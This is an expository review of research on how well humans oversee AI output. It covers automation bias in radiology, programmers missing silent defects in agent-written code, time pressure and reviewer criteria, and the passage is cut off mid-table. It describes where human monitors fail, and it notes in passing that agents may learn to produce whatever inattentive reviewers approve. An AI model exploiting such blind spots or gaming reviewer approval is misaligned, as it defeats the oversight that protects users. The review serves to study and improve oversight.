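Years of comparing fingerprints did not make experts better at comparing images in general. In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, fingerprint experts beat novices at matching unfamiliar prints, even when they saw the prints for only 400 milliseconds, but were about as accurate as novices at matching upside-down faces. A reviewer with a long record of catching errors in contracts may likewise have no advantage with code or medical advice.

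Experts can also miss an unexpected flaw in the material they specialize in. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes an experiment where one of the fingerprints contained an image of a gorilla. Experts were less likely than novices to notice it, even though they spent an average of 108 seconds on that pair and novices spent 55. The experts were much better at the matching task itself, getting 93% of answers right compared with 69% for novices.

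The gorilla had no bearing on whether the prints matched, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of fingerprint examination. The result matters more for people who check AI output, because an AI system can make mistakes that a human author wouldn't. An experienced code reviewer looks where human programmers tend to make mistakes. That habit may direct attention away from something an agent has done that no colleague would do, and a d′ measured on ordinary bugs won't reveal the weakness.

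### Radiologists who received wrong advice

Unlike a fingerprint examiner, an overseer usually sees an AI's answer as well as the evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether experience protects people from being misled when that answer is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from clearly benign to highly suspicious, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

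| Radiologists | Correct rating after correct advice | Correct rating after wrong advice | d′ (at least) | c (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0 | 0.84 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 | 0.52 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, counting a wrong rating after correct advice as a false alarm and a right rating after wrong advice as a hit. The true hit rates could be higher, because some readers may have rejected the wrong category they were advised to choose and then chosen another wrong one.

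All three groups of readers overrode correct advice about equally often, between 18% and 20% of the time, but they differed in how much wrong advice they caught. Taken at face value, experience raised d′ and lowered c. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow advice that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. But even the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time after wrong advice.

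It is unclear how much of that the AI caused. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the researchers acknowledged that they had not measured how the radiologists performed without AI. The 80% figures come from mammograms where the AI's advice was correct, and that advice may have raised the scores. The radiologists would probably have made some of the errors that followed wrong advice even without the AI.

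### Why the aneurysm specialists held steady

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists, three at each of three experience levels, looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with an AI system's marks and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there.

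Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 63% of these falsely marked spots as certainly free of an aneurysm, but only 23% when they could see the AI's marks. The moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 spots (63%) both with and without AI.

The form of the advice probably explains much of the contrast with the mammogram study. A false aneurysm mark points to one place on one artery, and a specialist who looks there can recognise a harmless loop or a small branching vessel. A wrong BI-RADS category gives a specialist nothing as specific to check, and neighbouring categories are easier to confuse. The false marks also appeared in half of the scans, which may have made the specialists more cautious. Misplaced initial trust is less likely to explain the contrast, because both experiments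 began with examples in which the AI was right.

The steady result comes from three readers and 30 ratings, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. All three were certified neuroradiologists with 4 to 14 years in this exact specialty, and other radiologists with long careers might not do as well.

Kim and colleagues tested only false marks. Readers may find it harder to catch an AI's error when it overlooks disease, because nothing draws their eye to the spot. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of this kind of error. When the AI wrongly indicated that a mammogram was clear, the share of cancers that the median reader caught fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cases less. Readers who resist an AI's false alarms may therefore still be misled by its omissions.

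The AI was both more useful and more harmful for the inexperienced readers. It raised the share of aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. But they recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false marks, compared with 9 when they read the same spots unaided. The very experienced readers recommended slightly fewer follow-up scans with AI than without.

Expertise doesn't determine where evaluators set their criterion for rejecting an AI's output. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. A specialist can be excellent at telling the AI's errors from its correct findings (a high d′) and still pass errors along because overriding the AI seems risky.

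### Residents and a language model's risk estimates

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, avoided a weakness of the mammogram study by pairing each case with both right and wrong advice. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports. For each report, half the residents saw a correct cancer risk estimate and the other half saw a wrong one.

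Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77% of cases when the AI's estimate was sound and in 45% when it was wrong. The rate for advanced residents barely changed, from 91% to 89%. If a departure from the AI's suggestion again counts as a flag, d′ is at least 0.6 for early-stage residents and at least 2.6 for advanced ones. Errors were most dangerous when the AI gave a malignant case a low risk, and early-stage residents' accuracy in those cases fell from 92% to 48%.

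The early-stage residents were somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates. They rated their confidence in the AI's figure from 1 to 5, with a median of 4 for sound estimates and 3 for wrong ones. The advanced residents' medians were 5 and 1. The groups may therefore have differed in whether they acted on their doubts as well as in whether they had them.

The study can't separate the effect of subject knowledge from that of practice, because the advanced residents had also spent more years reading scans and had all completed a dedicated breast-imaging rotation. The AI's errors were also large by design, with wrong estimates 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sound ones. An advanced resident who easily rejects a 10% risk for an obviously malignant description might still accept a subtler mistake. The residents also read written findings, so they didn't have to spot tumours in images.

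Professional qualification offers only partial protection elsewhere in radiology. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers X-rays of arms and hands, and feedback from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback improved accuracy in general, but not when the AI was wrong. Students also did not benefit on X-rays that showed an injury or disease.

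### Programmers who check AI-written code

Evidence from programming is less favourable to experience. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. The programmers read short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the function's result does not meet a stated condition.

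Participants flagged 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.33. Their confidence averaged around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both right and wrong answers. Accuracy was not predicted by programming experience, Python skill, experience writing assertions or use of language models.

One function in the study returns the elements that two lists share, without repeats. The wrong assertion looked plausible but kept duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it required [1, 1] instead of the correct answer, [1]. Only 10% of programmers flagged it, and about 8% flagged the correct assertion for the same function, so people could hardly tell the two apart.

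Kaufman and colleagues then watched ten more programmers think aloud. People did well when they could compare each part of an assertion with a stated requirement, and noticed, for example, that a requirement for whole numbers was missing. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. They often worked through an example that would make the assertion fail, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. This makes the duplicate error easy to miss, because it is nearly invisible until someone tries a list with a repeated number.

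The study found no effect of experience, but it may have missed one. Each programmer judged only ten assertions, too few to measure individual skill well, and noisy scores can hide a real correlation. The analysis also used accuracy, which can miss differences in the criterion for calling an assertion wrong. Because half of the assertions were wrong, experienced programmers could have used a different criterion from beginners and still been equally accurate.

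Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a more realistic job. A coding agent wrote a function for each of six tasks, and participants could read, run and edit the code and question the agent before handing the code off. Two functions were correct, two had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and two had a visible failure that the checks flagged with an explanation. Participants had been told that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

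Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, since they could not continue until the checks passed, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges, and 75% of participants fixed it. In another, the code merged back-to-back class bookings that should have stayed separate, and only 8% fixed it.

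Participants were nearly as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. They failed to resolve 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence for the six tasks stayed between 3.8 and 4.5, while the share of defects resolved ranged from 8% to 75%. An organisation therefore can't identify its weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

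Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the work. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in 5 of those they failed to see what it meant. To expose the refund error, for example, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero.

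In this study, programming skill did matter. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the beginners resolved about 2 of 12 defects and the advanced programmers 8 of 14. The correlation was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041).

The conflict with Kaufman and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. Dissanayake and colleagues counted a success only when the participant also repaired the code, and four times someone recognised a defect but failed to fix it. Repair requires programming skill that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't. Participants could also run experiments, and better programmers can think of better ones. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants wrongly "corrected" sound code, so d′ can't be calculated. The advanced programmers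 may have discriminated better or been more inclined to suspect a fault.

### Familiarity with AI's faults

Studies have so far not found that people who regularly use AI tools are better at checking their output. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with AI agents and the share of defects resolved, and Kaufman and colleagues found none between language-model use and accuracy. This makes sense because using a tool often is a poor way to learn its faults. For example, a programmer who accepts flawed code and never hears about the flaw learns only that the agent seems reliable.

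Teaching people about AI in general may not be enough either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Finding out whether the training made them less likely to be misled would require a comparison with untrained physicians.

Feedback on specific misses looks more promising. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks were more often relevant to the task and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. They recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%.

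Some of this gain could be a change of criterion. One participant said that failing a task in the first half "made me think there might be a trap" and led to more thorough checking. Participants had also had more practice by the second half, and the study had no group without feedback. An experiment testing whether feedback raises d′ would need to give feedback to only some reviewers and count all reviewers' false alarms on sound code as well as their correct detections.

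### Whether overseeing AI wears away skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people's expertise fades as they use the systems they are supposed to oversee. The discussion so far has treated a reviewer's expertise as lasting.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and follow events less closely, so they are least prepared to step in when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, arguing that people who hand over their work get less practice weighing evidence and solving problems, and that beginners may never acquire these skills. Experts are also at risk when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write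 in an unfamiliar programming language. Agents trained on the approvals of inattentive reviewers may also learn to produce whatever such reviewers will approve.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, so their argument depends on the studies they cite. The most relevant one concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Sánchez reports that doctors' detection rate without AI fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, after AI had become part of their routine.

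This is worrying, but it comes from one before-and-after comparison, in which patients or workloads could also have changed. Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs further testing and does not consider the size or duration of the effect established. Without a false-alarm rate, the detection rate also can't show whether doctors saw less well, searched less or needed more evidence before acting. The doctors did the original task without AI, so the study did not test whether they had become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, although a decline in one skill would plausibly affect the other.

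Their other evidence supports the claim less directly. One experiment found reduced connectivity between brain regions while people wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't measure how well they could find errors afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers who describe reviewing an agent's work as stultifying. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed made a similar complaint and called their own coding skills "rusty". These accounts deserve some weight, but the flat confidence ratings in both programming studies suggest that people are poor judges of their own checking ability.

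In the two programming studies, the heaviest AI users did no worse than the others. This is evidence against the claim that AI use quickly erodes people's ability to check its output, but it is weak because heavy users may have been better programmers to begin with and both studies relied on self-reported AI use.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often partway through a long plan. This is a good reason to think that overseeing an agent is harder, but it is not evidence that the overseer's skill declines, because a task can be hard from the start and stay equally hard.

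The phrase "degrades the overseer" also covers two different problems, fatigue and loss of skill. A reviewer who approves carelessly after three hours may recover after a break, but one who has forgotten how to do the underlying work will not. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation for tired reviewers, and regular work without AI to maintain skill. An organisation could gather the missing evidence by randomly assigning some reviewers to keep doing part of their work without AI, and testing all reviewers on sound and flawed outputs at the start and several months later. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, d′ should fall further among the reviewers who rely on AI throughout.

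## What time limits do to detection

Even skilled reviewers miss flaws when they have too little time. An organisation may set a time limit openly, as border agencies do with targets for clearing a queue, or create one by giving reviewers more AI output than they can read. In theory, haste should lower d′ for anyone who judges by gathering evidence. The task determines how much d′ falls in practice and whether the criterion also shifts.

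### Two models of haste

Suppose an overseer examines an output in a series of brief looks. Each look gives a noisy hint, and the hints average slightly higher for flawed outputs than for sound ones. After n looks, the gap between the average totals for flawed and sound outputs is n times as large as after one look, but the noise is only √n times as large, because random ups and downs partly cancel. d′ is the gap divided by the noise, so it grows in proportion to √n. If evidence arrives steadily, d′ grows with the square root of time, and cutting the time to a quarter halves it. An overseer who reaches a d′ of 2 after 40 seconds, with no bias toward flagging or passing outputs (c = 0), catches 84% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 16% of sound ones. After 10 seconds, the same overseer has a d′ of 1, catches 69% and wrongly flags 31%.

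Usually, though, overseers decide for themselves when they have seen enough. Psychologists describe such decisions with the *drift-diffusion model*. A running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts up if the output is flawed or down if it is sound, at an average speed v, while random noise of strength s jostles it. The overseer flags the output when the total reaches +a and passes it when the total reaches −a. Two formulas follow:

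accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. An overseer in a hurry sets a lower boundary, a, and so settles for less evidence. With v and s both equal to 1, the formulas give:

| Boundary a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 88% | 0.76 |
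| 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |

Lowering the boundary from 1 to 0.5 reduces time by about 70% and accuracy by 15 percentage points. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 adds more time than lowering it saves, but improves accuracy by only 7 points.

In this model, overseers also do better when they can divide up their own time. Someone who spends exactly 0.76 units on every output is right 81% of the time, compared with 88% for someone who averages 0.76 units but stops early on clear cases and spends longer on doubtful ones. A time limit for a whole batch should therefore do less harm than an equivalent limit on each item.

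Haste can also shift the criterion, even if the overseer's attitude stays the same. Suppose the overseer expects most outputs to be sound, so the running total starts at −0.25, slightly closer to "pass". With a boundary of 1, they catch 79% of flawed outputs and wrongly flag 6% of sound ones. If haste lowers the boundary to 0.5, they catch 46% and wrongly flag 10%. Their c rises from about 0.35 to 0.7 because the total now starts halfway to the "pass" boundary instead of a quarter of the way.

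The drift speed v depends on how much the overseer can learn from looking. If the overseer has no idea what a flaw would look like, v is zero and accuracy stays at 50% however long they take.

All of this is theory. The square-root rule assumes that the tenth look is as informative as the first, which is rarely true. Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model mainly for decisions that take a second or two, so there is little reason to expect its exact numbers to hold for an hour of code review.

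### Flaws in material that nobody reads

Both models also assume that the overseer looks at the whole output. But code review is partly a search, and a reviewer who runs out of time leaves some files unread. They miss every flaw in those files but also raise no false alarms there.

Suppose a reviewer with enough time flags 80% of flawed files and 10% of sound ones. If they lose half their time, they can either read every file more hastily, in which case the square-root rule applies, or read half the files properly and skip the rest.

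| | Flawed files flagged | Sound files flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Half the time, hastier look at every file | 70% | 17% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Half the time, half the files unread | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The two hurried reviews have nearly the same d′, but the reviewer who skips files finds far fewer flaws than the one who skims them all. The higher c is also misleading because it suggests a reluctance to flag flaws, while this reviewer is as willing as ever to flag what they read. A manager could tell the two cases apart by the false alarms, which rise when reviewers skim every file and fall when they skip some. Recording which files the reviewer opened would be simpler.

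### Headlines and faces against the clock

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, tested how a deadline affects people who see the whole item. They asked 760 Americans to judge 32 news headlines, half of them false. About half the participants had to answer within 6 seconds or lose the bonus for that headline, and the others had no time limit. The deadline was fairly mild, because people in a pilot study without one had taken a median of 6.9 seconds.

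Discrimination, which corresponds to d′, was 1.44 without the deadline and 1.17 with it. Overall accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6%. Under the square-root rule, that drop in d′ would correspond to about a third less time.

The deadline made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but not noticeably more trusting or suspicious. Response bias (c) went from −0.39 to −0.34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sultan and colleagues treat "true" as the "yes" response, so the negative values mean that both groups were reluctant to call headlines true and inclined to flag them as false.

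Sultan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people first judged headlines within 7 seconds while doing a second mental task, then reconsidered with no time limit. Their revised answers were better, mainly because they believed fewer false headlines. In an overseer's terms, the extra time produced more hits and few extra false alarms. Under the 6-second limit, by contrast, people got worse at judging both true and false headlines, but the second task may have contributed to this difference.

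*Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) reports a more lopsided effect of deadlines. Eighty students did a version of a passport officer's job, comparing 200 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed two different people. Recognising one of those 15 mismatches, like catching an impostor, counts as a hit. Students had to average 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair, as tracked by on-screen gauges, but could spend longer on a hard pair if they made up the time later.

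At 2 seconds, the students correctly identified 58% of the different-person pairs. In a second experiment, 60 other students had target times of 8 to 2 seconds and correctly identified 54% of these pairs at both 4 and 2 seconds, about 11 percentage points fewer than at 8 seconds. Accuracy on same-person pairs held roughly steady in both experiments. d′ fell slightly at the shorter targets. The criterion shifted clearly only in the second experiment, where students were more inclined to answer "same" at 4 seconds than at 6, which is equivalent to an overseer becoming more reluctant to flag problems.

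The longer targets did little harm partly because few students needed that much time. When they had 8 seconds, they averaged about 3. The figures for different-person pairs are also less reliable than they appear, because each student saw only three or four such pairs at each speed. In the first experiment, the evidence that time pressure hurt performance more on these pairs than on the others fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

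The kind of error that time pressure increases can depend on when in a session the pressure comes. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016), students judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person, and half of the pairs showed different people. Students whose time targets got shorter during the session became less accurate on different-person pairs, while those who started with the shortest targets did worse on same-person pairs when rushed. Both groups were worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart (lower d′) at the shortest target. The order mattered because both groups also drifted towards answering "same" as the session went on, whatever the speed.

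The 2017 experiments balanced the order of the blocks, so this drift is an unlikely explanation for their result. But the students knew that different-person pairs would be less common. That expectation could work like the head start towards "pass" in the drift-diffusion model, which predicts many more misses and few extra false alarms. People who check AI output usually expect most of it to be sound, so haste probably mainly increases their misses too.

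### AI advice under pressure

An overseer who is short of time can also save effort by trusting the AI. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. They worked against a 10-second countdown for half of the images in each round, and the image blurred when three-quarters of the time had passed.

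The researchers measured reliance on the AI as the distance between an expert's first and final estimates, divided by that distance plus the distance between the final estimate and the AI's. If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the expert's final estimate is 50%, reliance is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant increase. In this example, that increase would move the final estimate from 49.8% to 51%.

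It is unclear how much this matters for detecting errors. In the same experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*) found that a wrong AI estimate overturned an expert's correct one about 7% of the time. The countdown didn't make this more frequent, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger.

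*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of these data, found that experts gave the AI's estimate more weight in their final answers under the countdown, though they still gave slightly more to their own first estimates. AI help also improved performance overall and reduced the harm from the countdown. Relying more on the AI can be sensible if haste has damaged one's own judgment.

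A countdown that merely made experts less consistent could also raise the reliance score without making anyone trust the AI more. An expert who ignored the AI but happened to say 40% the first time and 46% the second would score 6/(14 + 6) = 0.3. And since the experts gave percentages instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's answer, the reliance scores can't be converted into d′ or c.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give a clearer view of discrimination. They asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI was right on exactly half of the 24 reviews. Every participant worked under three payment schemes:

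- 50 cents for each correct answer
- the same bonus, but a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer
- the same bonus, but only for correct answers given within 30 seconds

Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, some also saw the words that had influenced it, and some saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

Haduong and Smith report how often people kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, which is a kind of hit rate, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right. Failing to make that correction is a kind of false alarm. Among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, the 30-second limit significantly lowered both rates. With fewer hits and more false alarms, these people were worse at telling good advice from bad.

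Haduong and Smith attribute this to rushed people relying on the AI, and one participant described going along with the AI's verdict in the timed cases. But participants under time pressure also accepted less of the AI's correct advice, and greater trust alone would have had the opposite effect. The effect on accepting correct advice was unclear in a statistical model of all the conditions together, whereas pressure clearly lowered resistance to wrong advice. Participants averaged 20 seconds on the timed reviews although they had 30, so anxiety about the time limit may have contributed to their worse performance.

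The threat of losing money slowed participants down instead of speeding them up. They took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, yet their accuracy hardly changed. Without help, people judge these reviews correctly only about 55% of the time, so extra time gave them little more evidence to use. In the drift-diffusion model, the amount of evidence they required before deciding (a) rose, while the rate at which they gathered it (v) stayed close to zero.

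Money had more effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). People paid for correct answers requested AI advice much less often and were more willing to withhold judgment. In a follow-up experiment, where 853 people could not choose whether to receive advice, the money raised the share of correct answers only among those who received it.

These early results may not extend to other work. The pathology findings all come from the same 28 people, and in practice, pathologists face a pile of specimens instead of a countdown on each one. Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting older research on automation, in which people under time pressure relied on it more in one study and less in another.

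### Limits that reviewers set themselves

Much of the haste in checking AI output comes from reviewers' own decisions about what is worth reading. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. Twelve of the developers work at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards.

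How much developers checked depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, because colleagues would need to know how it worked. Another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. Repeated fixes made a full review more work, since an agent asked to correct one thing may change others, and a careful developer then has to read everything again.

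Many developers therefore used quicker checks than reading the code in full. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, a check that can't reveal departures from the plan. Some relied on test results, which expose only the failures somebody thought to test for. Several developers acknowledged that this works only if the tests are good. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to fix most of the defects that passed the automatic checks. Other developers skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd.

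Reading every line doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch the errors either. One developer who had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, said "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A reviewer who doesn't know what a mistake in Go looks like may gain little from the extra reading. Some developers compared the work of two agents and were reassured when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

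Rationing checks is reasonable because reviewers tend to find less in each additional minute. The developers also made better use of limited time by splitting work into small pieces and agreeing on a plan before the agent began, which made each output easier to judge. This raises v, the amount a reviewer learns per minute, and so improves accuracy without a longer review. This approach would be harder with agents that work alone for hours on a large task.

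Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure how many flaws got through, so we don't know which of these shortcuts are safe. People may also ration their time badly because they misjudge how hard a task is. The students who spent 3 seconds on a pair of faces when they had 8 seconds made many mistakes, and Fysh and Bindemann suggest they underestimated how hard it is to match strangers' faces.

### Whether experts lose less than novices

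The effect of time limits seems to depend on how the experts do the task. Thompson and Tangen (2014), in *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, showed pairs of fingerprints to 20 experts and 20 novices for either 2 or 60 seconds. The longer viewing time raised the experts' accuracy by 19.5 percentage points and the novices' by only 6.8. Given each group's average, that means experts improved from roughly 77% to 96% and novices from roughly 61% to 68%.

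Experts' accuracy therefore fell more than novices' when time was short, largely because it started higher. They still did better in 2 seconds than novices did in a minute. Most had told the researchers that they wouldn't be able to match prints accurately after such a brief look, so experts' opinions may be a poor guide to how much time they need.

The result also shows where the square-root rule fails. If the experts were about equally accurate on matching and non-matching pairs, their d′ was around 3.6 after 60 seconds and 1.5 after 2 seconds. The rule predicts a d′ of less than 0.7 for one-thirtieth of the time, so the first moments must have been far more informative than the later ones.

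Forensic face examiners lose their advantage over students when they have to hurry. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) compared published results for examiners and students with those of seven "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The examiners did no better than students after 2 seconds but outperformed them after 30, whereas the super-recognizers were already ahead at 2 seconds. Examiners learn to compare faces feature by feature, which takes longer than 2 seconds.

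Bindemann and colleagues criticised an experiment with the same two time limits because it always showed the faces for 2 seconds first and then showed the same faces again, so practice might explain some of the improvement. But practice alone wouldn't obviously explain why examiners improved more than students.

On a professional test of 20 difficult comparisons with no such limit, examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours and super-recognizers 1.1 hours, with no significant difference in accuracy. But the super-recognizers leaned towards answering "same person" and sometimes did so wrongly with great confidence. The examiners, using their slower method, never made that high-confidence mistake. In a job catching impostors, the super-recognizers would be too reluctant to flag people, despite their speed and skill.

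*The impact of time pressure on decision-making and visual search characteristics* reports that time pressure reduced accuracy among both expert and novice basketball players, but more so among novices. Basketball players practise making quick decisions, which document and code reviewers seldom do.

Extra time does little to help people who lack the relevant knowledge. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, people without radiology training had a d′ indistinguishable from zero when they judged mammograms, both after half a second and with no time limit. Experts have the same problem outside their field. In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, fingerprint experts did no better than novices on upside-down faces, even though they spent nearly twice as long on them (21.7 seconds compared with 11.1).

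None of these experiments involved AI output, and no study appears to have compared experts and novices checking an AI's work both with and without a deadline. The pathology experiment had no novices, and Haduong and Smith tested no experts. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but they didn't test whether experience also reduced the effect of the countdown. The fingerprint and face results suggest that a deadline would impair detection least for experts who recognise a flaw at a glance, and most for those who have to work through an output step by step, as a programmer does when testing unfamiliar code.

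## How rare errors and long sessions change what reviewers flag

Reviewers miss more flaws when they are rushed. They also miss more when they expect to find few, because they then want stronger evidence before flagging anything. Some of that caution is sensible, because false alarms can easily outnumber flaws when flaws are rare. Signal detection theory can show how much caution is justified if someone first decides how bad a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm.

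### The criterion that costs least

Suppose a share p of outputs is flawed and correct verdicts cost nothing. The average cost per output is then:

p × (1 − H) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × F × (cost of a false alarm)

To find the cheapest cut-off, take an output that looks suspicious to degree x. Passing it risks a miss, and that risk is proportional to p × (height of the flawed curve at x) × (cost of a miss). Flagging it risks a false alarm, in proportion to (1 − p) × (height of the sound curve at x) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when the first product is larger. That happens when the flawed curve is more than β times as high as the sound curve, where

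β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −d′/2 and +d′/2, the ratio of the two heights at x is exp(d′x). This equals β when x is ln β / d′, so the best criterion is:

c = ln β / d′

Reviewer A, from the first section, has a d′ of 1.68. If 1% of outputs are flawed and misses and false alarms are equally harmful, β is 99, ln β is about 4.6 and the best c is about 2.7. The table shows what Reviewer A should do with 10,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, as misses become more harmful.

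| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Flaws caught (of 100) | Sound outputs flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 30 | about 140 |
| 99 | 0 | 80 | about 1,980 |
| 1,000 | −1.4 | 99 | about 7,000 |

In the first row, Reviewer A makes 99 mistakes in total, compared with 100 for someone who approves everything unread. If misses and false alarms count equally, careful checking is hardly worth the effort. A reviewer who passes almost everything may therefore be responding rationally to the wrong incentives. Someone who flags sound code delays a colleague and hears about it the same day, while the damage from passing flawed code may appear months later and fall on somebody else. The organisation may think a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but for the reviewer the two could be almost equally bad.

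Greater skill also changes the best criterion. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and 1% of outputs are flawed, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 should set c at about 1.5. They would then catch 49 of the 100 flaws and wrongly flag about 12 sound outputs.

People follow the formula only loosely. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them faster and more accurately, but when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. Paying reviewers more for each flaw they catch would probably help, but it may not cancel the effect of rarity.

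### Rare targets in visual search

The *low-prevalence effect* is people's tendency to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with displays that somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated the effect with young adults who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. These are the results for the ten participants who could not change their answers, with d′ and c calculated from the average rates:

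| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
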